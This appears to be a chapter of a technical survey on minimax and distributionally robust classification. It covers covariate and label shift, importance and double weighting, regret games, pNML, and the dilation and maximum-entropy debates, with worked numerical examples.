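With two labels, the ratio multiplies the log odds. Suppose the score alone gives "ill" a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4. At an input with a ratio of 0.25, the odds become $4^{0.25}=1.41$ and the probability 0.59. At a ratio of 0, where the source has no data, the probability is 0.5. At a ratio of 4, the odds are 256 and the probability is 0.996. Uncertain labels at such an input would change the source averages a lot and add little to the target loss, so the adversary makes them nearly certain.

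Training doesn't require target labels. The dual objective is $\mathbb E_{\text{trg}}\log Z-\theta\cdot\tau$. Differentiating it produces a factor of $r(x)$, which turns the average over target inputs into one over source inputs. The gradient is therefore the predicted source average of each feature minus the recorded one. Liu and Ziebart use gradient descent, which reaches the global optimum because the problem is convex.

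### Importance weighting

The older remedy, which Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed in 2000, keeps the logistic formula and multiplies each training example's loss by $P_{\text{trg}}(x)/P_{\text{src}}(x)$. The expected weighted loss equals the target loss if every input in the target can also occur in the source.

Liu and Ziebart show that this method solves the same game under a stronger assumption, that the adversary must match the reweighted source averages at the target inputs. Both the loss and the constraints then refer to the target, so the ratio drops out of the score. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) treats the two methods as the ends of a range, and the choice depends on how far we expect each feature's average to generalise.

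We can compare them on the $\pm1$ example, with a source average of 0.6 for $xy$. Half of the source inputs are $1$, but 80% of the target inputs are, so the source-to-target ratios are 0.625 at $x=1$ and 2.5 at $x=-1$. The robust predictor gives agreement between $x$ and $y$ a probability of 0.66 at $x=1$ and 0.94 at $x=-1$. The table shows expected log loss on the target for three ways the source average could have come about, assuming importance weighting has unlimited data.

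| True agreement at $x=1$ and $x=-1$ | Plain logistic regression | Importance weighting | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 100% | 0.667 | 0.627 | 0.558 |
| 80%, 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.558 |
| 100%, 60% | 0.334 | 0.279 | 0.558 |

The robust predictor has the best worst case, but it does twice as badly as importance weighting in the last row. More informative features narrow this gap. If the label $y$ is a second feature, the two averages determine both agreement rates, and the robust predictor outputs them despite the shift. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2017) makes the same point, that the method may need many more features before it becomes confident where the target data are.

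With finite data, importance weighting can have a very high variance. Suppose 1% of the hospital's patients are over 80, compared with half of the clinic's. Patients over 80 then get a weight of 50, and the others get about 0.5. In a sample of 1,000, ten people have half of the total weight, and by the usual formula the sample is equivalent to only about 40 equally weighted patients. Liu and Ziebart note that the known error bounds for importance weighting require the average weight under the target distribution to be finite. If both populations are normally distributed with the same mean, that average is infinite once the target's variance is at least twice the source's.

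Importance-weighted logistic regression also still extrapolates confidently to inputs far from the data, whereas the robust predictor becomes less confident there. With a ratio of 0.02 for patients over 80, the robust predictor turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.507, so half of the clinic's patients get predictions close to 0.5 unless some feature is specific to their age group.

### The first experiments

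In 2014, Liu and Ziebart compared the methods on four public datasets with two classes. They drew biased source samples and unbiased target samples 50 times for each dataset and measured log loss in bits, so always predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 1. The robust method's loss was significantly below 1 on all four datasets. Plain and importance-weighted logistic regression had losses significantly above 1 on three of them (Mushroom, Car and Tic-tac-toe), even with heavy penalties on the weights. On the fourth, Nursery, both logistic regressions did better than the robust method because the patterns they extrapolated held in the target.

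Always predicting 0.5 is an easy baseline to beat, but the two competing methods did worse, largely because they were overconfident. Heavier penalties would have reduced their log loss to 1, but one can't choose the penalty by ordinary cross-validation without target labels. The robust method needed only a mild penalty, based on the sampling error in the source averages.

### What if the density ratio is wrong?

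Liu and Ziebart treated estimating the ratio as a separate problem. A common solution is to train a second classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If the two samples are the same size and this classifier assigns probability $s$ to an input coming from the source, the estimated ratio is $s/(1-s)$. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that if the second classifier's log loss is close to the best achievable, its ratio is the exact ratio of two distributions that are close to the true ones in KL divergence. The estimate can still have large errors where either distribution has little weight, and the paper truncates the ratio before using it.

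Importance weighting is sensitive to errors in $s$ when $s$ is near 0, and the robust predictor is sensitive to them when $s$ is near 1. Suppose the true $s$ is 0.01 and the classifier estimates 0.02. The importance weight falls from 99 to 49, which roughly halves the example's influence. The robust predictor hardly changes, since it turns a probability of 0.8 into about 0.5 with either value. Now suppose the true $s$ is 0.99 and the estimate is 0.98. The importance weight is close to zero either way, but the robust predictor multiplies its log odds by 49 instead of 99. If it favours the wrong label, its loss is 68 nats with the estimate and 137 nats with the true value. Liu and Ziebart therefore bound the ratio in their experiments.

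An error in the ratio also invalidates the guarantee. In the $\pm1$ example, treating the ratio as 1 everywhere gives plain logistic regression, for which the calculated value of the game is 0.500 nats but the true worst case is 0.667. If someone gets the direction of the shift wrong and believes that 80% of target inputs are $-1$, the calculated value is 0.558 and the true worst case is 1.00, which is higher than the 0.693 from giving each class probability 1/2.

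*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) observes that ratios without an upper limit are common and finds that their tails are crucial for controlling the error. Much of the theory nevertheless assumes that the ratio is bounded or known exactly, as *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out. The importance weights must average 1 over the source, which provides a simple check, but most methods don't enforce identities of this kind, according to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026).

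The ratio is harder to estimate for images and text because they have so many dimensions. *Learning Calibrated Uncertainties for Domain Shift* (2020) scales a deep classifier's confidence as Liu and Ziebart do, using a network that separates source from target images. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) estimates the ratio from a learned representation instead of the original inputs, so the estimate converges faster. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) gets the ratio from an existing model that matches images with captions, so there is no separate estimator to train.

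A cruder precaution is to raise the importance weights to a power between 0 and 1. This reduces the variance but corrects less of the shift. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on factors including the severity of the shift, the noise and the accuracy of the estimated ratio. All of these are unknown in practice.

### Weighting both samples

Importance weights become too large where the target is much denser than the source, and the robust predictor's multipliers become too large where the source is much denser than the target. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, limit both. They give each training example a weight $\beta(x)$ and multiply the score at each target input by $\alpha(x)$, where

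$$\beta(x)=\min\Bigl(\frac{P_{\text{trg}}(x)}{P_{\text{src}}(x)},\,C\Bigr),\qquad \alpha(x)=\min\Bigl(C\,\frac{P_{\text{src}}(x)}{P_{\text{trg}}(x)},\,1\Bigr).$$

For any cap $C$, the weights satisfy $\alpha P_{\text{trg}}=\beta P_{\text{src}}$ at every input. The $\beta$-weighted average of a feature over the source is therefore an unbiased estimate of its $\alpha$-weighted average over the target, and the adversary must match that estimate. Under log loss, the predictor has the form $e^{\alpha(x)\,\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$, rescaled to sum to one over the classes.

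The next table uses a cap of 2. Each cell gives the weight of a training example at that input, then the prediction when the score alone would give 0.8.

| Target density relative to source | Importance weighting | Robust | Double weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| no source data | none, 0.80 | none, 0.50 | none, 0.50 |
| 4 times | 4, 0.80 | 1, 0.59 | 2, 0.67 |
| equal | 1, 0.80 | 1, 0.80 | 1, 0.80 |
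| one quarter | 0.25, 0.80 | 1, 0.996 | 0.25, 0.80 |

If the largest importance weight is $B$, capping the weights at $B/\sqrt D$ improves the error bound as much as having $D$ times as many training examples. For example, lowering the maximum weight from 50 to 25 improves the bound as much as quadrupling the data. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the bound measures the distance from the value of the game with exact averages, and that value also depends on the cap. With a cap near zero, the averages are very accurate but the predictor answers 0.5 almost everywhere.

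Segovia-Martín and colleagues find both sets of weights by making the weighted samples as similar as possible across a large collection of features. This extends kernel mean matching, which adjusts only the training weights. They choose the $D$ that gives the game its lowest value and use the smallest slack that leaves the adversary a valid choice. That slack doesn't ensure coverage, so the game's value is only a rough guide to the target loss.

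They tested the method on 21 shifts with 100 random splits of each. These are some of the percentage error rates:

| Data | Importance weighting | Robust | Kernel mean matching | Double weighting, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups, computing or science | 41 | 42 | 40 | 22 |
| Newsgroups, recreation or talk | 40 | 41 | 38 | 15 |
| Blood, shift along main component | 48 | 44 | 30 | 28 |
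| Haberman, shift in third feature | 33 | 36 | 42 | 36 |

The log loss version matched or beat all five earlier methods on 17 of the 21 shifts. The large gains were all on the five newsgroup tasks, where the shift came from the passage of time rather than artificial sampling. On the other 16, it never beat the best earlier method by more than two points. That earlier method was often one that bounds the weights by comparing the target with a mixture of both populations, so limiting large weights may account for much of the improvement. The tests also measured only errors, so they didn't capture any benefit from the robust method's more cautious probabilities.

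### When class frequencies change

Label shift is easy to correct if we know the new class frequencies. Suppose half of the training emails were spam and a classifier gives an email a spam probability of 0.8, or odds of 4. If only 20% of emails are now spam, the prior odds of spam have fallen from 1 to 0.25. We therefore multiply the email's odds by 0.25, which gives odds of 1 and a probability of 0.5.

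If we don't know the new frequencies, we can estimate them from unlabelled emails. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of spam and 10% of genuine emails, and it flags 24% of the new emails. The share of spam must be 20%, since $0.8\times0.2+0.1\times0.8=0.24$. This estimate is noisy when there are few emails, and *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) constructs confidence regions for the resulting class weights. Such a region could serve as an ambiguity set.

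Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, address the case where there are no new data, or where one model has to work in many places. Their adversary chooses class frequencies $\pi$ within a KL ball around the training frequencies $\hat p$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\hat p)\le\rho}\ \sum_y\pi(y)\,\bar\ell_y(\theta),$$

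where $\bar\ell_y$ is the average loss on class $y$. This is the same kind of ball over classes that Hu and colleagues tested with linear models. Every example of a class gets the same weight, $\pi(y)/\hat p(y)$.

Their algorithm, AdvShift, alternates between the two players. For each random batch, it takes an ordinary training step with the current class weights, then updates the adversary by

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\ \propto\ \bigl(\pi(y)\,\hat p(y)^{a}\bigr)^{1/(1+a)}\,e^{\eta\,g(y)} .$$

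Here $g(y)$ estimates the loss on class $y$ from the batch, and $\eta$ is a step size. The exponential moves weight to classes with high losses. The term $a$ is zero while $\pi$ is inside the ball and positive outside it, where it pulls $\pi$ back towards the training frequencies. This avoids solving a constrained problem at every step. Because noise in $g$ enters through an exponential, Zhang and colleagues also cap the losses at 2 and keep every class frequency above zero.

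They trained a ResNet-50 image network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With ordinary training, the average error was about 24%, but some classes had errors near 80%. They then measured each model's error under the worst class frequencies within various KL distances. AdvShift lowered this error by up to about 8 percentage points on the training images but only about 2.5 on the validation images. Training from the start on a fixed set of worst-case frequencies worked less well and significantly increased the error on the easy classes.

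The best training radius was 0.1, although the tests used distances up to 3, which is enough to put all the weight evenly on 50 of the 1,000 classes. Larger training radii made the optimisation unstable and widened the gap between training and validation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the radius didn't match the robustness they obtained, even on the training set.

The KL divergence of a shift is also a poor predictor of the harm it does. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) tested a classifier on data with exactly known label probabilities. Accuracy stayed between 97.4% and 97.7% when the frequencies of three classes shifted by 0.018 to 0.293 nats, but it fell sharply under input noise of similar KL divergence. Across all the shifts tested, KL divergence explained only about 4% of the variation in lost accuracy. A label-shift adversary is therefore most useful when some classes are much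 harder to classify than others, as on ImageNet.

### A recent test with language models

*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) combines the predictions of eight language models with 4 to 24 billion parameters, including Phi-4 and GPT-oss-20B. It leaves the models unchanged and learns only how much weight to give each one. The loss is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the label, but the adversary again shifts class frequencies under a KL penalty.

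Instead of a radius, they fix an acceptable loss $t$ and look for the smallest $\kappa$ such that

$$\text{loss under }\pi\ \le\ t+\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\hat p)\quad\text{for every }\pi .$$

This $\kappa$ plays the same role as the multiplier $\beta$ in the dual for a KL ball. The KL-ball method fixes the size of the shift and minimises the worst-case loss. This method, robust satisficing, instead fixes a target loss and minimises how fast the loss can rise above it as the shift grows. The table compares its accuracy with that of ordinary training of the weights and of group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group.

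| Test | Ordinary | Group DRO | Satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 film reviews, hardest class only | 28.3% | 32.5% | 36.3% |
| TREC questions, hardest class only | 67.1% | 69.9% | 72.0% |
| CivilComments, worst demographic group | 56.8% | 57.7% | 59.7% |
| HuffPost headlines, worst later year | 76.8% | 75.6% | 77.2% |

Both robust methods helped most when the whole test set came from the hardest class, which is the most extreme shift in class frequencies. On headlines from later years, group DRO did worse than ordinary training, and satisficing gained only 0.4 points. Satisficing also has a setting, $t$, that must be tuned. On SST-5, it did better than group DRO under the severe shift only when $t$ was above about 0.75, and higher values reduced accuracy when there was no shift. Averaged over all shift sizes on SST-5, satisficing beat the best single model by only 0.4 points.

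### Tasks that keep changing

Some populations drift continually, and each new batch of data may be too small to train on alone. Álvarez, Mazuelas and Lozano (2025), in *Supervised Learning with Evolving Tasks and Performance Guarantees*, treat each batch as a separate task and update the adversary's set as the data drift. They assume the true feature averages follow a random walk, so consecutive tasks are the most similar.

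For each feature, let $\hat\tau$ be the average in the new batch, with squared standard error $s$. Let $\tau_{\text{old}}$ be the estimate for the previous task, with expected squared error $s_{\text{old}}$, and let $d$ be the expected squared change between tasks. The new estimate and its expected squared error are

$$\tau_{\text{new}}=\tau_{\text{old}}+k\,(\hat\tau-\tau_{\text{old}}),\qquad s_{\text{new}}=k\,s,\qquad k=\frac{s_{\text{old}}+d}{s+s_{\text{old}}+d} .$$

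These are the equations of the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects. The slack is then proportional to $\sqrt{s_{\text{new}}}$, and the rest of the game is unchanged. Each feature has its own $d$, so the estimate for a stable feature can use many past batches, while the estimate for a fast-changing one depends mostly on the latest batch.

Suppose a feature has variance 1, each batch has 100 examples and $d=0.0025$. After two batches, $k$ is 0.56 and the estimate is as accurate as one from 180 examples. After many batches, accuracy levels off at the equivalent of about 256 examples, because older data are too outdated to help. A second pass, backward through the batches, uses later batches to improve the classifiers for earlier tasks.

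Álvarez and colleagues use the error count as the loss, but their construction of the set doesn't depend on the loss, so it would also work for log loss. Their slack was only 0.7 estimated standard errors, which covers a typical average about half the time. Still, on simulated data with a slowly rotating decision boundary, the average value of the game was slightly above the average error.

The table shows percentage error rates with 10 and 100 examples per task, compared with the best of three earlier methods for learning a sequence of tasks.

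| Data | Best earlier method | Evolving minimax classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 38.6 / 19.4 | 14.2 / 9.4 |
| DomainNet images | 47.6 / 30.3 | 33.8 / 24.5 |
| Digits, rotation changing gradually | 36.3 / 32.0 | 37.0 / 21.0 |
| Digits, rotation chosen at random | 19.3 / 18.3 | 44.1 / 24.7 |

In the last row, each task's rotation is independent of the previous task's, so the random-walk assumption is false. With 10 examples per task, the minimax classifier then made more than twice as many errors as the best earlier method.

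## Is the worst expected loss the right thing to minimise?

Expected log loss is entropy plus divergence. Better predictions reduce the divergence but not the entropy, which comes from the labels themselves. Minimising the largest total loss may therefore prioritise situations where every predictor does badly over others where a good prediction would help.

Suppose a hospital has to choose one of two classifiers to use in both radiology and the emergency department. Labels in radiology are easy to predict, while those in the emergency department are hard even for the best possible classifier.

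| Department | Lowest achievable loss | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Emergency | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The minimax criterion selects B, because its largest loss is 0.65 and A's is 0.66. Choosing B lowers the loss in the emergency department by 0.01 nats but makes the loss in radiology five times as large. The usual reply is to minimise the largest regret instead, where regret is the loss minus the lowest achievable loss in the same department. A's largest regret is 0.02 and B's is 0.42, so this criterion selects A. But the hospital then has to estimate the lowest achievable losses, and an error in those estimates could change the choice.

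### The redundancy–capacity theorem

As we saw with KL balls, the regret against a competitor who knows the true distribution $p$ is the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$. In the simplest regret game, the predictor therefore solves

$$\min_q\ \max_{p\in\mathcal U}\ \mathrm{KL}(p\|q).$$

Suppose the probability that a machine part is faulty could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Predicting 0.5, the value with the largest entropy, minimises the worst expected loss, while predicting 0.2 minimises the worst regret.

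| True probability of a fault | Entropy | Loss and regret of saying 0.5 | Loss and regret of saying 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693, 0.693 | 0.223, 0.223 |
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.693, 0.193 | 0.500, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693, 0 | 0.916, 0.223 |

The second answer costs 0.223 nats more if half of the parts are faulty, but saves 0.470 if none are.

The redundancy–capacity theorem gives the solution in general. Imagine that the adversary draws a distribution $p_\theta$ from the set with prior probabilities $w$, and let $m_w=\sum_\theta w_\theta\,p_\theta$ be the resulting mixture. The predictor's average regret splits into two parts:

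$$\sum_\theta w_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|q)=\sum_\theta w_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|m_w)+\mathrm{KL}(m_w\|q).$$

The predictor's best answer is the mixture, which removes the second part and leaves the mutual information between $\theta$ and the label. The adversary therefore chooses the prior that maximises this mutual information. By the minimax theorem, the order of play doesn't matter, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret equals this maximum.

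Engineers call that number the capacity of a communication channel. It limits how fast someone can send messages by choosing $\theta$ when the receiver sees only the label. They call the regret "redundancy" when it is measured as extra code length. In the example, the adversary's best prior puts 60% on a fault probability of 0 and 40% on 0.5. The mixture's fault probability is 0.2, and the mutual information is $0.500-0.4\times0.693=0.223$ nats.

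Grünwald and Dawid obtain the theorem by replacing the loss in a game with the corresponding regret. They show that, broadly, their minimax theorems hold for the new game whenever they hold for the old one. In the earlier example with three labels and a mean of 2.5, minimising the largest regret instead of the largest expected loss changes the optimal prediction from $(0.116, 0.268, 0.616)$ to $(0.137, 0.227, 0.637)$. The largest regret falls from 0.339 to 0.274 nats, while the largest expected loss rises from 0.901 to 0.967.

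### When the competitor knows too much

Minimising this kind of regret instead usually makes very little difference for a classifier with moment constraints. Divergence is convex in $p$, so the regret is largest at a corner of the adversary's set. If there are $m$ constraints and $n$ distinct training inputs, at most $m$ inputs have uncertain labels at any corner. The average entropy there is at most $(m/n)\log K$, so the best worst-case regret is within that amount of the game's original value. With two labels, 100 features and 10,000 inputs, the difference is at most 0.007 nats.

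In the ten-email example, each of the adversary's corners labels exactly four of the five *invoice* emails as spam and leaves no label uncertain. A competitor who knows those labels has zero loss, so regret equals loss and the predictor gives the same answers as before.

This weakens the original objection, since the adversary can cause as much expected loss with perfectly predictable labels as with random ones. It also means regret is useful only when measured against a weaker competitor, such as the best model in a limited family.

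### Predictive normalised maximum likelihood

*Universal Supervised Learning for Individual Data* (Fogel and Feder, 2018) builds a game around such a competitor. The training examples and the test input $x$ are fixed, with no assumption that they come from any distribution, and the adversary picks the test label. A competitor who knew that label could choose the model that gives it the highest probability, but Fogel and Feder consider that competitor too powerful. Theirs knows the label but not which example is the test, so it has to choose the model that best fits the training and test examples together.

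For each possible label $y$, let $\hat\theta(y)$ be the weights after fitting the model to the training set plus the example $(x,y)$. The optimal prediction is

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\hat\theta(y)}(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}p_{\hat\theta(y')}(y'\mid x)} .$$

Fogel and Feder call this predictive normalised maximum likelihood (pNML). For each possible label, the predictor adds the test input with that label to the training data, refits the model, and records the probability that the refitted model gives to that label. It then rescales these probabilities to add up to one. The regret is the logarithm of their sum before rescaling, whichever label occurs. Any other prediction gives some label a lower probability, so the adversary can cause a larger regret by picking that label.

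Suppose the model is a single unknown probability of a 1, and three trials have given three 1s. If the next result is another 1, the best-fitting probability of a 1 is $4/4=1$. If the next result is a 0, the best-fitting probability of a 0 is $1/4$. These two probabilities sum to 1.25, so pNML gives another 1 a probability of $1/1.25=0.8$, and its regret is $\ln 1.25=0.223$ nats. Ordinary maximum likelihood would give another 1 a probability of 1, so its loss would be infinite if a 0 came up.

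In general, if label $y$ occurred in $n_y$ of $N$ trials with $K$ possible labels, pNML assigns it probability $(n_y+1)/(N+K)$. This is Laplace smoothing with one added to every count. The regret, $\ln\frac{N+K}{N+1}$, shrinks roughly as $1/N$.

The regret also differs between test inputs. It is close to zero if the added label hardly affects the fit, and large if the fit follows whichever label one adds. Fogel and Feder suggest using it to warn that the training data are uninformative about a particular input. They simulated a model with one threshold and a constant label probability on each side. The average regret was high near the threshold, where one more label could move the threshold, and the high-regret region narrowed as the sample grew. But a small regret doesn't imply a small loss. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the regret is 0.001 nats and the expected loss is about 0.693.

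A very flexible model makes the method useless in its pure form. If a neural network can fit any label added to its training set, each refitted network gives its own label probability 1. The prediction is then uniform and the regret is $\log K$. To avoid this, Fogel and Feder replace the best fit with the output of an actual training procedure, which may include a penalty or stop after a fixed number of steps. The same formula applies, but the competitor must use that procedure too. *Deep pNML* (2019) applies the idea to neural networks and reports better accuracy and log loss than ordinary training, especially in the worst cases. The method takes considerable computation, since a full refit for every possible label would mean ten training runs for each handwritten digit tested.

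Fogel and Feder compare their method, pNML, with Farnia and Tse's. Both use the training data to rule out implausible possibilities rather than to select a single model. One can also view pNML as a game in which the competitor may use any model whose likelihood on the training data is above a threshold. With a very strict threshold, this reduces to ordinary training, and with no threshold, the training data become irrelevant. Fogel and Feder concede that comparing the predictor with the competitor may seem unfair, because only the predictor knows which example is the test. They also propose a version that averages the regret over every choice of test example, but could only find upper bounds for it.

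### Whole sequences and combined models

Yuri Shtarkov solved an earlier version of this game in 1987, in which the predictor assigns a probability to an entire sequence of $n$ labels and competes with the model that fits the sequence best in hindsight. As *Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026) explains, the optimal predictor assigns each sequence its likelihood under the best-fitting model, divided by the sum of these likelihoods over all sequences, and the logarithm of that sum is again the regret.

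For four binary labels and a single unknown probability, the sum is 3.22 and the total regret is 1.17 nats. After three 1s, this predictor gives a fourth 1 a probability of 0.905, compared with 0.8 for pNML. The probabilities differ because Shtarkov's competitor is scored on all four labels, while pNML's is scored only on the last. The sequential game becomes harder when there are inputs. Fogel and Feder note that in some simple cases a model fits the whole sequence perfectly in hindsight, yet every predictor that must predict the labels one at a time fails.

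Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026) also use the regret game to combine generative models in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*. They start with several expert models, each trained on one domain, such as code or encyclopedia articles. A small network called a gate sets the weight of each expert on each input. The adversary chooses the mixture of domains, and the gate minimises the divergence from the worst mixture. They use divergence instead of log loss because the entropy changes with the mixture, so an adversary maximising log loss could favour domains that are simply hard to predict.

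If the domains don't overlap and the mixture is balanced, their bound on the combined model's divergence is no higher than the worst expert's own. The balance matters because the combined model has to divide its probability among the domains, so with ten domains at least one gets a tenth or less. If all the data then come from that domain, the divergence is at least $\ln 10=2.30$ nats per data point, as the redundancy–capacity theorem also implies. This is small if a data point is a long document. In tests that included Wikipedia, code and web text, the gated model could outperform a single model trained on everything, particularly where learning one domain interfered with learning another.

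### When seeing the input changes the answer

Another objection concerns when the predictor plans, and changing the score doesn't address it. Suppose a label $Y$ is 1 with probability 0.9. A binary input $X$ takes each of its values half the time, but nobody knows how $X$ relates to $Y$.

A predictor that plans before seeing the input should answer 0.9 whichever value it sees. The adversary can make $X$ and $Y$ independent, so that the input is useless and the conditional entropy is 0.325 nats. Always answering 0.9 guarantees exactly that expected loss, because its average loss depends only on how often $Y$ is 1.

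Now suppose the predictor sees the input and plans again. The probabilities of a 1 at the two inputs must average 0.9, so the probability at the observed input could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1. Entropy is largest in this range at 0.8, where the guaranteed loss is 0.500 nats. The same is true of the other input, so we can tell in advance that planning again will change the answer to 0.8.

| Answer at both inputs | Expected loss over both inputs | Worst expected loss at the input seen |
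|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.545 |
| 0.8 | 0.362 | 0.500 |

Always changing to 0.8 raises the average log loss by 0.037 nats, whichever distribution in the set is true. The input also replaces the predictor's probability of 0.9 with a less precise range. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, call this dilation and point out that it conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free evidence is never worth refusing.

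Teddy Seidenfeld later pointed out that a predictor that replans after each observation would accept extra loss to avoid seeing the input. In this example, it would accept up to 0.175 nats. He took this as evidence against replanning and, more broadly, as a problem for minimax reasoning. In 2003, Thomas Augustin thought there were sound arguments for both planning ahead and replanning.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, argue that the two answers solve two different games. In one, the adversary chooses the distribution before anyone sees the input. In the other, it chooses afterwards and can make that input difficult to classify. Each answer is optimal in its own game, so the supposed inconsistency comes from switching from one game to the other.

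They also identify a condition, which economists call rectangularity, that removes the conflict. It requires the set to contain every combination of its possible input frequencies with its possible label probabilities at each input. The set in the example isn't rectangular, because 0.8 is possible at either input but not at both. If we add the missing combinations, planning ahead also gives 0.8 and a loss of 0.500. This restores consistency by discarding the knowledge that $Y$ is 1 in 90% of cases.

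### Committing in advance

Only one of the two kinds of ambiguity set from earlier sections meets this condition. With fixed input frequencies and a separate KL ball at each input, the set is rectangular, so it doesn't matter whether the predictor plans before or after seeing the input. Moment constraints link the inputs, so the timing matters a great deal. In the ten-email example, the spam probabilities of the five *invoice* emails add up to four. If the predictor plans after seeing one of these emails, the adversary can set that email's probability to 0 and the other four to 1, or it can set that email's probability to 1. The minimax prediction is then 0.5 for every email, the same as it would be without the sample.

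The logistic regression game therefore makes sense only if the predictor commits to its answers in advance. This assumption is natural for software, because someone trains the classifier before the inputs arrive, the same function handles all of them, and its owner cares about the total loss. A predictor that replanned at each input would guard against a different distribution each time, although only one can be true.

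Grünwald and Halpern defend ignoring some inputs in *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014). A doctor may know how common flu and tuberculosis are without knowing how either relates to a patient's address. If every relation is possible, ignoring the address is minimax optimal. It is also reliable, meaning that the doctor's expected loss equals the loss the doctor calculates.

Grünwald and Halpern use the Monty Hall problem to show that neither using the input fully nor ignoring it is always the best plan. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car, and the host opens another door to reveal a goat. If there is a small charge $\epsilon$ for switching, a contestant who plans ahead should always switch. A contestant who ignores the opened door stays, while one who replans after it opens switches with probability $1/(2+\epsilon)$, slightly less than half the time.

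Committing in advance is a disadvantage when the average loss isn't what matters. If someone uses the classifier only when $X=1$, answering 0.9 can lose 0.545 nats every time, with no easier cases to offset the loss. The same problem arises if mistakes are more serious at some inputs, unless the loss in the game reflects this. The set should then describe those inputs separately.

The statistician Peter Walley avoided the reversal by ranking one strategy at least as high as another only if its expected loss is no higher under every distribution in the set. Before the predictor sees the input, 0.9 ranks above 0.8. Afterwards, each has the lower expected loss under some distribution, so the rule no longer ranks them. The ranking never reverses, but the predictor can't use the rule to choose between them when it has to make a prediction.

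### Learning an average

A related objection arises when the predictor learns a new constraint instead of a new input. Suppose a Bayesian begins with equal probabilities for labels 1, 2 and 3, and plans to adopt the maximum entropy distribution after learning their mean. Label 2 will then get a probability below 1/3 at any mean other than 2. For example, it will get 0.268 if the mean is 2.5.

The rules of probability require the Bayesian's present probability for label 2 to equal the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later. An average of numbers that are at most 1/3 can equal 1/3 only if they all do. The plan is therefore coherent only for someone who is already certain that the mean is 2 and so has nothing to learn. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony published this argument in 1971. Grünwald and Dawid accept that their more general games also conflict with Bayesian updating.

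In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink (1996) traces part of the dispute to an earlier step, the choice of a rule for turning data into a constraint. The usual rule sets an expectation equal to a sample average. Uffink finds Jaynes's justification for this rule unsatisfactory and shows that other rules lead to very different probabilities. The choice of rule also affects whether there is a conflict with Bayesian updating at all. One alternative is to allow slack from a confidence interval, which has a clearer justification because it assumes only that the true average is probably near the sample average.

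Others have defended the principle. In *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, Williamson (2009) argues that the disagreement counts against Bayesian updating, not against maximum entropy. In *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, Caticha (2021) treats both as special cases of a single method, which moves from a prior to the closest distribution that satisfies the new information. That distribution is the usual Bayesian posterior when the information is that an event has occurred, and the maximum entropy distribution relative to the prior when the information is an average.

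A simpler defence of the game against Friedman and Shimony is that their argument applies to beliefs, while 0.268 is only part of a strategy. This defence doesn't work if users read the classifier's output as a degree of belief, as many do.

### Two breeds of dog

The minimax prediction also depends on the choice of labels. With no data and the labels "cat" and "dog", it gives "cat" a probability of 1/2. Splitting "dog" into "terrier" and "poodle" lowers that to 1/3, even though the split adds no information about the animals.

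Grünwald describes the same puzzle with two observers, one of whom can't tell two of the three outcomes apart. Part of the answer is that the observers are playing different games. A predictor with three labels is penalised for getting the breed wrong, so the adversary benefits from making breeds hard to guess. If only the species counts, the adversary maximises the entropy of the species, and the probability of "cat" returns to 1/2 however many breeds there are. In classification, the task often determines which labels to use, but reusing the output for another task can increase the worst-case loss. Someone who adds up the breed probabilities to predict the species gives "cat" 1/3, which makes the worst-case loss 1.099 nats instead of 0.693.

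A more general reply is to measure entropy relative to a reference distribution. With no constraints, the predictor then reports the reference. If the reference gives "cat" 1/2 and each of the two dog breeds 1/4, "cat" gets 1/2 in both the two-label and three-label descriptions. If the reference gives each of the three labels 1/3, "cat" gets 1/3 in both, as long as the two-label version gives "dog" the combined 2/3.

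This makes the answers consistent, but someone still has to choose the reference. Grünwald thinks that physical knowledge sometimes makes the choice natural. For example, the symmetry of a die suggests treating its six faces alike. In a betting game, the odds determine the reference. In machine learning, an existing model or the class frequencies from a large sample can serve as the reference. Without such information, Grünwald accepts that only the uniform reference remains, and he considers this the most problematic case by far. The guarantee is always relative to the chosen reference.

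Data reduce the problem more convincingly. If half of the animals in the training data are cats and the adversary must match that frequency, "cat" gets a probability of 1/2 whether or not the list of labels includes breeds. The description then matters only where the constraints leave the adversary some freedom.

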